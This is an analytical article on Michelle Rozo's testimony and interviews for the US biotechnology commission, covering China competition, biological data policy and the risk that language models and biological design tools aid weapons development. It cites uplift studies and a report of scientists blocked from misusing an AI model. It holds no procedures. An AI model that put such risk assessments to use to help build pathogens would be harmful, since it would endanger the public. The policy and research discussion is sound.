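# Michelle Rozo's Testimony and Interviews on the Findings of the US Biotechnology Commission

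## Rozo, the commission and its findings

Michelle Rozo is a molecular biologist and vice chair of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary body that the US Congress set up to advise it on biotechnology and national security. Biotechnology here means designing and engineering living systems, for example by editing genes or growing industrial chemicals in microbes. Since early 2024 Rozo has presented the commission's work in hearings and interviews, focusing mainly on artificial intelligence, biological data, the danger of misuse and competition with China. In its final report, published in April 2025, the commission made 49 recommendations to Congress and called for at least $15 billion of federal money over five years.

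### From the laboratory to the White House

Rozo earned a doctorate in biology at Johns Hopkins University and studied severe infectious diseases as a staff scientist at the Naval Medical Research Center at Fort Detrick, Maryland. According to her official biography, NSCEB's *Dr. Michelle Rozo*, she was also principal director for biotechnology in the Defense Department's research and engineering office and, in 2021 and 2022, director of technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography, *Michelle Rozo*, also lists a fellowship in the office of the Democratic senator Bob Casey and a State Department post in Cooperative Threat Reduction, the US effort to keep dangerous weapons and materials abroad out of the wrong hands.

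Outside the commission, Rozo is vice president of technical capabilities at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that finds and backs technology for US security agencies. One of the commission's priority proposals is a fund, under a manager from outside government, that would invest in startups important to national security, which is close to what In-Q-Tel already does. This overlap matters a little when weighing her views, because she is not a detached observer of the industry. It does not imply anything improper, and Congress wanted members with professional experience in the field.

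### An adviser without a vote

Congress created the commission in section 1091 of the fiscal year 2022 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly US defense policy law. Its model was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which finished its work in 2021 under Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt now sits on the biotechnology commission.

U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023) provides for a commission of 12 members. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee each pick two members, one from their own chamber and one from outside Congress. The party leaders of the House and Senate pick the other four. The two committee chairs jointly name the commission's chair, and the two senior minority members jointly name its vice chair.

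Rozo was not among the eight members whom the Office of Senator Todd Young (2022) listed that March. She became vice chair at the turn of the year, when Jason Kelly, co-founder and chief executive of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, became chair, as ExecutiveGov (2023) reported. Kelly led the commission until 12 September 2024, when Todd Young replaced him, according to the press release *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024). Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, had been a commissioner from the start. Kelly went back to running Ginkgo full time. The law provides for 12 commissioners, but the final report lists only 11, probably because Kelly had left.

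The commission's formal purpose is to study what emerging biotechnology means for the Defense Department's current and future work, and to make recommendations. Congress told it to consider a much wider set of matters, including global competitiveness, the workforce, ethics, international standards and data sharing. Federal agencies must give it the information it asks for, but it can't otherwise bind them, pass laws or fund programs. All 49 of its recommendations are requests to Congress. Four of its commissioners sit in Congress and can introduce bills themselves: Young and Alex Padilla in the Senate, and Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna in the House.

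The timetable slipped more than once. Congress first asked for an interim report within a year, by early 2023, and a final report within two, by early 2024. The commission submitted the interim report in December 2023, and Young had publicly commended it by 10 January, according to Ripon Advance's *Young applauds interim report from National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. The commission promised the final report for December 2024, then for early 2025, and delivered it in April 2025.

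The commission's closing date also moved. Under the original law the commission was to end 18 months after its final report, so a report in December 2024 would have meant June 2026. On 1 October 2024 Khanna introduced the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024), which would have allowed six more months for the final report and fixed the commission's end at 31 December 2026. The commissioners still cited the 18-month rule when they published in April 2025, but in its September 2026 newsletter NSCEB (2026) gave 31 December 2026 as the day its legal authority expires.

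### What the commissioners concluded

The final report, NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), came out on 8 April 2025. The commissioners had met and interviewed more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries, and every commissioner endorsed the report. It also has a classified annex.

The commission's central finding is that China is close to dominating biotechnology after treating it as a strategic priority for 20 years, and that the United States has about three years to respond. In their opening letter, Young and Rozo write that a little over a year earlier the commission had still thought the United States was ahead, but that the country now "is falling behind in key areas".

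In 2010, 45 percent of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology (the branch that builds new biological parts and systems) came from the United States and 13 percent from China. By 2023, the American share had fallen to 7 percent and the Chinese share had risen to 60 percent. A 2024 industry survey found that 79 percent of US biopharmaceutical companies relied on Chinese-based manufacturers for at least some of their production. The commissioners also blame the federal government. In the introduction, which the commission also published separately as *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?*, they cite the lack of a federal strategy, regulation that slows products down, and federal research spending that fell from nearly 2 percent of national output in the 1960s to 0.6 percent.

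These figures support the claims that China has caught up in research and that American drug makers depend on it. They don't show who leads overall, and the commissioners themselves say the United States still has more biotechnology patents, companies and Nobel laureates than any other country.

It is harder to accept the commissioners' warning that the United States will never catch up if China is first to reach the "ChatGPT moment" they expect in biotechnology, a sudden technical leap followed by wide public use. In their own examples, latecomers catch up. China was far behind in biotechnology and closed much of the gap in two decades. In the commissioners' favorite analogy, the United States neglected military aviation before the First World War but later dominated it. The commissioners answer that AI now compresses decades of progress into years, and that a country that controls a supply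 chain can cut off its rivals, as China did with gallium and germanium in late 2024. These are good reasons to worry about falling behind, but they don't show that the United States could never catch up.

The trade publication BioCentury, in *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025), pointed out that the commission had finished the report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in university research funding and pushed out a quarter of the Food and Drug Administration's staff. BioCentury put the completion in 2024, while the commission dates the end of its research to February 2025. Either date is too early for the report's diagnosis of American weakness to include these events, which were some of the largest changes to American research in 2025.

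### Forty-nine requests and a price

The commissioners want the United States to innovate faster and China to slow down. They sort their 49 recommendations into six groups and mark 18 as priorities by writing that Congress "must" act instead of "should".

| Group | Recommendations | Priorities | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National priority | 3 | 1 | A National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President |
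| Private sector | 13 | 6 | A ban on certain Chinese suppliers for companies that work with US security agencies or the health department |
| Defense | 10 | 3 | Limits on US investment in Chinese biotechnology that could threaten security |
| Research and innovation | 9 | 4 | A single entry point to the country's biological data |
| Workforce | 7 | 3 | Biotechnology training for federal employees |
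| Allies and partners | 7 | 1 | Use of a State Department technology fund for biotechnology |

*National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), the Congressional Research Service's summary for lawmakers, gives the same count of 49 and the same minimum of $15 billion over five years. The commissioners present this spending as a way to draw in private capital. One research program, to make biology "predictably engineerable" as electrical circuits are, would need at least $5 billion over those five years. A Defense Department program for factories that use microbes to make military chemicals and materials would need $762 million. The commissioners argue for spending now partly to avoid an outlay on the scale of the CHIPS Act of 2022, with which Congress tried to win back semiconductor manufacturing after the United States had lost most of it.

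### AI and the data it learns from

The commission calls the combination of AI and biotechnology AIxBio, and its reasoning about AI mostly concerns data. Just as large language models such as those behind ChatGPT learn from text, biological design tools learn from DNA sequences, protein structures and other measurements of living things. These tools help scientists predict how a molecule will behave or design a new one.

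The commissioners' main example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein and won its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold worked because scientists had spent decades filling a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with structures mostly determined one at a time, each with a strict description of the measurement's quality. Few other kinds of biological data are as well organized, so a researcher who wants to train a model often has to find the datasets, clean each one and join them by hand.

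Four recommendations follow from this:

- The Department of Energy would build a "Web of Biological Data", with controls on access that depend on how sensitive the data are.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would define what makes data ready for AI, including a raw format, machine-readable descriptions and availability to software within a year of collection. Recipients of federal money who produce large datasets would have to comply.
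- The Interior Department would sequence the genomes of plants, animals, fungi and microbes, starting in five national parks, then 20 more, then on other public land.
- The National Science Foundation would pay for at least five new "cloud labs", automated laboratories that scientists run from a distance.

The case for better data is strong, and AlphaFold supports it. The commissioners' expectation that decades of breakthroughs will soon happen in "mere years" is less well supported, because design is only one step. They cite a lung drug that Insilico Medicine announced in 2023 as the first fully AI-generated drug. Insilico did not dose the first patient in the drug's Phase 3 trial until September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

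The other half of the data policy is defensive. The commissioners accuse China of collecting open data from abroad while closing off its own. They ask Congress to oversee two 2024 measures, an executive order and a law on data brokers, that restrict the flow of sensitive personal data to adversaries. They also warn that what counts as sensitive can change. Scientists thought data on gut microbes was harmless until large collections revealed signatures that can identify a person.

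### Misuse

The commissioners bluntly criticize the government's record on preventing misuse. They write that it relies on moratoriums, which stop research outright, and on lists of dangerous organisms, which work badly for anything new. Officials took 13 years to update their guidance on gene synthesis screening, the checks that DNA makers run on orders and customers. Those checks were still voluntary in February 2025. The government also doesn't routinely measure whether its rules make anyone safer, so it cannot know how much they improve security or how much research they prevent.

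One of the commission's 49 recommendations asks Congress to direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" research. The commissioners outline one way to do this, which is to create a new body, probably in the Commerce Department. It would look for emerging risks, fund new safety tools, enforce gene synthesis screening, license the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and work with other countries on standards.

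This chapter describes AI as one of the techniques that the old rules don't adequately cover, and as a possible aid in judging whether an unfamiliar DNA sequence is dangerous. None of the 49 recommendations calls for testing or licensing AI models. The remedy looks modest given that the commissioners warn elsewhere in the report of adversaries who engineer lethal pathogens that nobody can trace. Part of the reason is that they chose to leave biological defense in general to another panel, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

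### Rozo on the record

Rozo's main testimony spans two and a half years. The first body in the table, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), is a separate panel that advises Congress and holds hearings but is not a congressional committee.

| Body | Date | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|
| USCC | 1 February 2024 | Written statement and hearing transcript |
| House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation | Week of 7 April 2025 | Committee hearing; press excerpts of Young's remarks |
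| Senate Finance Subcommittee on Health Care | 4 August 2026 | Prepared testimony |

*Senator Young testifies about China biotech threats in House Armed Services Committee* (GIANT fm) identifies the subcommittee that held the House hearing and places Young's testimony in the week of the report's release. NSCEB (2026) offers the August 2026 testimony as a download. Rozo also gave an interview in 2024 and several more about the final report. Kelly, not Rozo, testified for the commission at the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party hearing on 7 March 2024, alongside Tara O'Toole and Charles Clancy.

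Rozo separates the commission's positions from her own views, and the distinction affects how much weight a remark carries. The final report is fully the commission's position, since every commissioner reviewed it and agreed to it. A joint statement with the chair is close to that, such as the 10 June response to the Pentagon's updated list of Chinese military companies (NSCEB, 2026). When she answers a senator or an interviewer, she may be repeating the report or giving her own forecast, which is not a commission finding even though she is vice chair. The distinction mattered even more in February 2024, because the commission had published only an interim report and had not yet agreed on its final recommendations.

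## The 2024 testimony and interview: AI, biological data and misuse

Rozo testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) on 1 February 2024, on a panel about China's commercial use of new technologies. Her testimony consisted of a prepared statement (Rozo, 2024), a shorter opening speech, and answers to the commissioners. The transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (USCC, 2024), includes the speech and answers.

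That spring she and Jason Kelly, who was still NSCEB's chair, gave a long interview to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. *Biotech 101* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2024), published on 25 March, contains the first part, and *Biotech 201* contains the second. Kelly did nearly all the talking in the first part, and some of the boldest claims are his alone, including his prediction that AI would become superhuman at designing DNA long before it became superhuman at drafting contracts, and his statement that biology's "ChatGPT moment" had to happen in the United States first.

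### Why data came first

Rozo's argument about AI starts with how biological models learn. They find patterns in examples, so they need many good ones. Kelly explained on ChinaTalk that a gene is a string of letters, and a neural network can learn from it much as a language model learns from a sentence. Developers hide some letters, train the network to predict them by correcting its mistakes, and repeat the process. Kelly added that, besides sequences, the model needs labels that describe what each gene does.

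Rozo said scientists had sequenced only "one drop of the entire ocean" of genomic data. In her view, the contest is therefore still open, and the country with the largest or most diverse collection has a chance to win.

She then turned to China, where policy had placed AI and biology researchers together and supported clusters of companies around them. The state had also set up the China National GeneBank, which stores tens of millions of biological samples with their genetic information. She told the commissioners that researchers outside China cannot use it, while anyone can use the comparable American databases. Another Chinese center for genetic data, founded in 2019, drew on scientists who had worked at American universities and the US National Institutes of Health. The US government had not made the combination of AI and biology a priority on the same scale.

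In her written statement, Rozo concluded that it "appears" that the Chinese system "is better oriented" to this research. In her speech, she said more tentatively that it "may be better oriented".

The weaker version fits her evidence better. Nearly everything she listed was an input, such as a policy, a building or a collection of samples. She also wrote that it was hard to judge where the two countries stood, that the race looked close, and that the United States did not track Chinese biotechnology the way it tracked Chinese AI or hypersonic weapons. AlphaFold is also evidence against the stronger version, since it grew out of an open archive rather than a state plan to merge the two fields.

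### BioMap, Insilico and the signs of a breakthrough

Rozo cited results from two companies. BioMap, co-founded by the owner of the Chinese search company Baidu, had built a life-science model with more than 100 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. BioMap called it the largest of its kind. Insilico Medicine said that AI had cut the discovery stage of drug development from several years to 18 months, at a fraction of the usual cost.

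Both figures came from the companies. Rozo attributed BioMap's to "their online marketing" and introduced Insilico's with "the company claims". BioMap's figure measures model size, which is a poor guide to how well a model predicts, so it would not show a Chinese lead even if it were exact.

Insilico took its lung drug, rentosertib, into Phase 3 in September 2026, which is further than most skeptics of AI drug discovery would have guessed. But the 18-month claim dates from 2021 at the latest, so at least five years passed between the discovery and the start of the last big trial. Insilico is also an odd example of the Chinese system's strengths, because Rozo herself described it as having headquarters in both Hong Kong and New York.

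In the interview, Chris Miller, a co-host and the author of *Chip War*, asked how anyone would know that biology's ChatGPT moment had arrived. Kelly said he didn't know. Rozo said that nearly 95 percent of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and that AI-designed drugs succeeded perhaps 6 to 8 percent of the time. She would take a success rate of 70 or 80 percent as a sign of change. Her other sign was working designs unlike anything in nature.

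Jordan Schneider, the host, objected that even 50 percent would require a model of the whole human body. Kelly answered that a network needs only enough examples to learn the pattern, just as ChatGPT can imitate Shakespeare without a model of his head. Rozo gave a more modest and probably more useful answer, which was that AI can also help choose the right patients for a trial and speed up manufacturing.

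By her measure, the moment had not come by late 2026, because one drug in Phase 3 is not evidence of a success rate. She also warned that it might pass unnoticed because private companies own most of the tools and data. That worry is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison with ChatGPT, which mattered because the public could use it. The warning is also hard to test, because outsiders would struggle to tell whether a Chinese company had hidden a breakthrough or not made one.

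### BGI and its customers' data

Rozo's most detailed example was BGI, a Chinese company she called "the Huawei of DNA sequencing". BGI sells machines that read DNA, which laboratories can use to keep their results in-house, and also a sequencing service, which lets BGI see its customers' results. Illumina, the American company with about 80 percent of the world market, mainly sells machines, and according to Rozo no major American company offered the service.

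BGI received state support early on. In 2010 the China Development Bank gave it a ten-year loan of $1.5 billion, and BGI bought 128 top-end sequencing machines, which gave it the largest sequencing capacity in the world. In 2013 it acquired Complete Genomics, an American company whose technology helped it build its own machines. The government also chose BGI to build and run the GeneBank, and in 2021 BGI received more than $30 million in subsidies from state funds.

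This support makes BGI's sequencing cheap, and in 2020 the company said it could read a human genome for $100. The low prices attract American hospitals and universities, whose samples give BGI data from more varied groups of people that it can use to improve its products. Rozo said Chinese law also requires companies like BGI to share data with the government.

The first half of this account is solid, though American decisions also helped build BGI. The 128 machines came from Illumina. The US committee that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks cleared the Complete Genomics deal, and a rival bid from Illumina had run into American antitrust concerns. The price advantage may not have lasted. Kelly told ChinaTalk that Illumina and BGI were both at about $100 per genome.

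The evidence is weakest on whether American data has reached the Chinese state. Rozo wrote that BGI's data "could be directed" towards the Communist Party's interests, and said that American data "may be fueling" China's priorities. When Commissioner Kimberly Glas asked how much American genetic information China held, Rozo said that nobody had given NSCEB a full assessment. Its information on the GeneBank was probably out of date and mostly concerned plants, animals and microbes. Her example of theft was the 2015 hack of the health insurer Anthem, which exposed 78.8 million records. The stolen items she listed were names, Social Security numbers and health identification numbers, not DNA.

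BGI says that it is not state-owned and works only for civilian and scientific purposes. Rozo countered that BGI has taken part in at least 12 joint studies with the Chinese military since 2010, and that the Commerce Department restricted exports to the company over the risk of surveillance and military use. This evidence gives hospitals reason to hesitate before sending samples to BGI, but it doesn't show that any American patient's genome reached the Chinese military.

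### "Run faster" or "slow competitors down"

Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked whether the law should stop American scientists from joining foreign talent programs, and whether it should keep Chinese companies from processing or storing genetic data. Rozo declined to recommend either measure because NSCEB had "not developed and endorsed" a policy on them.

"Either we can run faster or we can slow competitors down," Rozo said, and NSCEB was looking at both. She noted that Congress already had proposals to keep federal money from Chinese suppliers of services such as sequencing, which is the idea behind the BIOSECURE Act. She added that much of biotechnology is still laboratory research, so rules written for an established industry such as semiconductors might not transfer well. Friedberg also had doubts about slowing China down, asking how anyone could restrict basic science that researchers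 publish openly.

On data she went a little further, saying that she spoke "in my personal capacity". She doubted that the United States could, or would want to, lock its data away as China does. She preferred data that is accessible but secure. Some researchers might have access to only certain datasets, and protection against hacking would let users trust that nobody had altered the data. She said the Chinese collection would matter less if the United States built databases large enough to rival it. When Friedberg pressed her on whether such data would be open to everyone, she said there was no official position.

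This personal view later became something close to policy, as the 2025 final report included much the same idea in its "Web of Biological Data", where access depends on sensitivity. Kelly wanted something more open. His models were Common Crawl and ImageNet, free collections of web text and labeled images that AI researchers could use without asking permission. He argued that the government should pay for such a resource because no venture capitalist would.

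The two ideas conflict more than either of them admitted. Every check on who may use a dataset excludes some people who might have used it to build the next AlphaFold. But Rozo also told ChinaTalk that the genetic information behind new products could help someone develop biological weapons that evade detection. If she was right, a bigger American database increases both the benefit and the danger, and completely open access to the most sensitive data is hard to defend.

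### Misuse: two kinds of model

Misuse took up little of the hearing. When Commissioner Randall Schriver asked what "wild success" for China would look like, Rozo briefly mentioned misuse by a country with different ethics, then spent most of her answer on supply chains. Her example was BDO, an industrial chemical with a $5 billion market supplied mainly from Xinjiang. An American company planned to make it from Iowa corn with engineered cells.

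Jacob Helberg, a co-chair of the hearing, asked how vulnerable the country was to a biological attack. Rozo said that biotechnology had sped up the response to COVID-19 but that nobody would call the country prepared. She distinguished large language models from biological design tools, and said that the design tools were the ones with "the potential to create novel biological agents in the future". She said that this ability was not yet robust and that the tools still took a lot of expertise to use, but that developers should put guardrails in place as they built them.

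Her answer drew on NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a short paper from that January, which sorts the risk by tool and by user.

| | Amateur | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | May wrongly believe they know enough to make a weapon | No current concern |
| Biological design tool | No current concern, because the tools are too hard to use | Could design more harmful pathogens, or ones that evade screening |

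The paper argued that language models offered nothing beyond what was already on the internet and could not replace hands-on training. It conceded that few studies had measured the risk of either kind of tool. Its writers were NSCEB staff, but they noted that the contents did not necessarily represent positions the commission had adopted. Rozo presented the distinction to the USCC as "our findings", which makes it sound more settled than it was.

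Helberg then said he understood that it was now possible to develop pathogens aimed at people with a particular genetic profile, or at whole groups. "I have not seen that that's technically possible," Rozo replied. In the interview a few weeks later, Schneider asked half-jokingly whether someone could make a drug that killed only him, and she said it was "theoretically possible". This doesn't contradict her earlier answer, which was about what people can do now. Quoting only the second answer would make her sound more alarmed than she was, especially as she went on to say that the science was still early. She said AI worked "somewhat well" for small molecules, was just beginning to work for proteins, and was still some way from working for viruses.

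### Language models since 2024

Her low estimate of the risk from language models was common and remained so for more than a year. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) still described the present risks of combining AI with biology as "low", while warning that they would grow as the technology advanced. But that year several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would give meaningful help to a novice.

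Two later experiments bear on different parts of her claim. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a study in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory between June and August 2025, some with language models and others with only the internet. Their five tasks together simulated a piece of virology work. The language-model group did not complete significantly more of this work, although it scored somewhat higher on four of the tasks. This is good evidence for Rozo's position, at least for the models available that summer.

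The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. These findings are hard to reconcile with the staff paper's view that a language model adds nothing to a web search.

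Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice, which may help explain why the novices struggled in the laboratory. Newer models give better advice, so the reassuring result of 2025 may not hold for the models of late 2026. The usual explanation for the novices' difficulties is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up only by doing the work. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already argued that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier could create a false sense of security. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, make a similar case from long laboratory experience.

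There is also evidence on the other side. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models better at biology questions but still struggling to finish a complete design task. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, cautions that such tests are not a close measure of real danger.

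The staff saw no current concern about experts using language models, and of all the boxes in their paper, this one has aged worst. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't establish what the scientists intended or how much the models helped them. Still, the decision to block trained scientists shows that the company was concerned about such use.

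### Design tools since 2024

Rozo's view of biological design tools has held up better, partly because few people have tested it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of these tools, and judged that an agent that spreads is harder to design than a toxic molecule. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, said in July that models could design single molecules, but that designing whole viruses and bacteria was still in the future. Rozo had given ChinaTalk roughly the same order.

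AI-enabled biological tools have multiplied, however. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a count of 1,107 in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together. Analysts closely examined 57 of the leading tools and found that 61.5 percent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that 23 percent of high-performing biological tools have misuse potential. If both figures describe the same 57 tools, as the arithmetic suggests, 13 were potentially dangerous and eight of those were fully open-source.

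Eight is a small number, but it matters for the guardrails Rozo wanted because a developer can't refuse requests or close accounts once someone has downloaded an open tool, as it can when a model runs on the company's own computers. NSCEB never settled what the guardrails should be.

By 2026 the distinction between the two kinds of model was also becoming less clear. At a January meeting that NSCEB officials attended, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) heard a version of Rozo's distinction in which both kinds now carried risk. Language models could give more people dangerous knowledge, and design tools could increase what skilled people can do. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists both among the reasons capabilities once confined to state programs are reaching others. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) found that language models scored higher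 on a measure of biological risk when they could use biological tools.

In January 2024, NSCEB's staff wrote that a chatbot able to help amateurs program a design tool was "still far from a reality", but noted that one company had already announced a chatbot to run its own suite of tools. Rozo's main reassurance to the USCC was that design tools took expertise to use. A language model that operates such a tool supplies some of that expertise, so a rule that covers only design tools, or only language models, would miss the combination.

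## The April 2025 House testimony and the interviews on the final report

The commission published its final report on 8 April 2025, and Rozo and Young presented it that afternoon to the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation. Part of the audience already agreed with them, since Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, and Stephanie Bice, who introduced Rozo, were both commissioners. This account is based on Rozo's prepared statement, *Testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo* (2025), and not on the questions that followed, which are on video in NTD's *CITI Hearing on Emerging Biotech Security Report*.

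### The argument to the House

Rozo began by saying that modern biotechnology is less than a century old and that, for most of that time, living things were too complicated for scientists to make full use of them. She argued that AI and better engineering methods were now removing this limit, since AI models could predict protein structures and design drugs. She concluded that the "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology was arriving and that decades of breakthroughs were about to "happen seemingly overnight".

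A year before the hearing, she had named two signs to ChinaTalk: a far higher success rate for AI-designed drugs, and working designs unlike anything in nature. She gave the House no evidence of either. Three weeks after the hearing, she was more cautious at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, where she called biology "still a field of discovery, but almost a field of design", according to the transcript of *Building Resilience* (2025). That is easier to defend than her claim to the House, because "almost" could mean the change is still several years away.

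She then argued that the United States had invented modern biotechnology and was now letting its strengths waste away. She repeated the report's complaints about strategy, funding and data, and called the country's infrastructure and its ability to attract talent "second-rate".

Rozo put the most weight on a market failure. Investors know how to fund new medicines, she said, but largely ignore companies working in farming, industrial manufacturing, energy, health security or defense. She also said China was having a "DeepSeek moment" in drugs, a reference to the Chinese AI company whose cheap, capable model had startled American rivals that January. Chinese companies were making medicines faster and at lower cost, including some that were the first of their kind, and multinational drug makers were buying the rights to them. She warned that the same could happen next in farming, then in industry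 and even defense.

Rozo wanted the government to simplify the route to market, exempt some products from unnecessary regulation, invest in start-ups and become a better customer. She also wanted it to push back against what she called China's "brute force economic tactics".

Rozo's claim about investors is her reason for wanting the government to invest and buy, but she gave the House no figures to support it. Her written statement of February 2024 had included some related figures. In 2018 the United States spent $200 billion on basic and applied research, and China spent $77 billion. But China put about 80 percent of its research and development money into turning existing knowledge into products, compared with 62 percent in the United States. She argued in that statement that China often starts from published American research and pays for the later steps, which the United States leaves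 to companies and venture capital.

These figures show a difference between the two systems, but investors may still be right to avoid farming or industrial biotechnology. A bulk chemical made by microbes usually has to compete with cheap petroleum, while a new drug can sell at a high price for years. Government buying makes most sense when a product has security value that private customers won't pay for, such as a domestic source of a chemical the military needs. It is harder to justify when the product simply costs too much.

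Rozo told BioCentury that part of the commission's proposed investment fund of about $1 billion would be reserved for biotechnology, but she did not think the whole fund needed to be specific to the field. How much the fund would help the companies she described as neglected would then depend on how much was reserved and whether the manager spent that money on something other than drugs.

### Blood for the battlefield

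Rozo's most detailed military example was dried blood. Doctors call the period just after a serious injury the "golden hour" because treatment then most improves the chance of survival. A soldier bleeding heavily needs blood, but donated blood has to stay cold and expires within weeks, so a medic far from a hospital may have none.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, was paying for work on a substitute. Rozo described a container of dried red blood cells, platelets and plasma. The medic would crack it like a glow stick to mix the contents into usable blood. She said this "turns the 'golden hour' into a 'golden day'".

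She told the House that "we can" do this, although the technology was still under development. She was more careful on 18 June 2025 at the convention of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the industry's trade association. According to Bio.News' *NSCEB members tell BIO 2025 about biotech and national security* (2025), she said the Defense Department was "working on shelf-stable blood" that "could revolutionize" care for soldiers and people in rural America.

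The need is real, and a powder that keeps without refrigeration would be very useful. But the "golden day" is a slogan, not a trial result. A transfusion replaces lost blood but doesn't close the wound, so someone with internal bleeding still needs a surgeon soon. The example gives little support to the first part of her argument, since she did not say that AI had any role in it. It supports her point about the government as a customer much better.

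Angela Belcher, a scientist and fellow commissioner, added at the same convention that military projects with a commercial market will stay available when defense money stops. One of her examples was a carbon material, made with bacteria, that neutralizes chemical weapons and may also increase the capacity of oxygen tanks.

### Where the researcher-years come from

In her House statement, Rozo said that predicting protein structures and designing drugs as current AI models do would previously have taken "hundreds of millions of researcher-years".

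She gave no source, but the figure closely matches one from Google DeepMind (2025), which says that AlphaFold 2 has predicted more than 200 million structures and that solving them by experiment would take hundreds of millions of years. The figure probably comes from allowing about one year per structure. Fortune (2020) cited an estimate from University of Toronto researchers that finding one protein's structure with X-rays takes about 12 months, so 200 million structures would take about 200 million years.

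The total depends heavily on the time assumed for each protein, which UC Davis puts at months to years. It is 50 million years at three months per protein and a billion at five years, roughly the length of a doctorate. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, used the higher figure when he spoke of "a billion years of PhD time", the University of Cambridge reported. Google DeepMind's *Solving an extinction mystery* also gives "up to 1 billion".

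A bigger problem is that nobody would have done all this work without AlphaFold. At $120,000 each, 200 million structures would cost $24 trillion. By 2021 scientists had solved only about 100,000 over several decades, or one for every 2,000 in AlphaFold's database. They chose proteins that mattered to them, and could often infer one structure from another when two proteins were closely related. Researchers would therefore never have spent most of the years in the total. On another page, Google DeepMind says a little more carefully that AlphaFold has "potentially saved" this time.

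The calculation also has smaller problems. A structure takes twelve months from start to finish, but one researcher may work on several at once. AlphaFold's results are predictions, some much less certain than others, so scientists still test the important ones in a laboratory. The calculation covers only protein structures, so it provides no evidence about drug design, to which Rozo also applied the number.

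AlphaFold is still a significant achievement. Millions of people have used the database, and their work is a better guide to its value than a hypothetical workforce. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) examined 5 million academic publications, among other records, to measure AlphaFold 2's effects. It noted that robust evidence of AI's effects across science was still limited. Rozo's number measures how much faster a computer can now do one task, so it can't be used to estimate how much faster biology as a whole is moving.

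### The patent claim and its missing caveat

Rozo told the House that China first surpassed the United States in international patent applications in 2019, and that many of the Chinese applications were for agricultural uses of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. She cited this as evidence that China's "DeepSeek moment" might spread to farming.

Rozo had used nearly the same evidence in February 2024, when China's share of all international patent applications was 22 percent. She warned then that the number of patents "does not necessarily indicate tangible advancements", though it did show China's growing interest in agricultural biotechnology. She omitted this warning in April 2025, when she used the patents to suggest that China might soon out-innovate the United States in farming.

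The claim about CRISPR had also become stronger. In 2024 she wrote that China had applied for such patents but didn't say how many. She cited a news story published in 2019, which can't have counted all of that year's applications. The total of 22 percent covers every field of technology, so it doesn't measure farming in particular.

She also left out the reasons her 2024 statement gave for Chinese agriculture falling short of its goals, including poor soil, scarce water and the slow adoption of modern methods. A five-minute opening speech has little room for qualifications, but she could have added the one about patents in a single clause.

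Rozo had better evidence. China spends more on agricultural research than either the United States or the European Union, as she told the House. Spending doesn't guarantee results either, but it at least measures sustained effort in the relevant field.

### Misuse, from silence to a detailed plan

In her prepared statement, Rozo described AI only as an accelerator. She did not mention that the same tools might help someone make a weapon, although she had discussed that risk with the USCC and ChinaTalk the year before.

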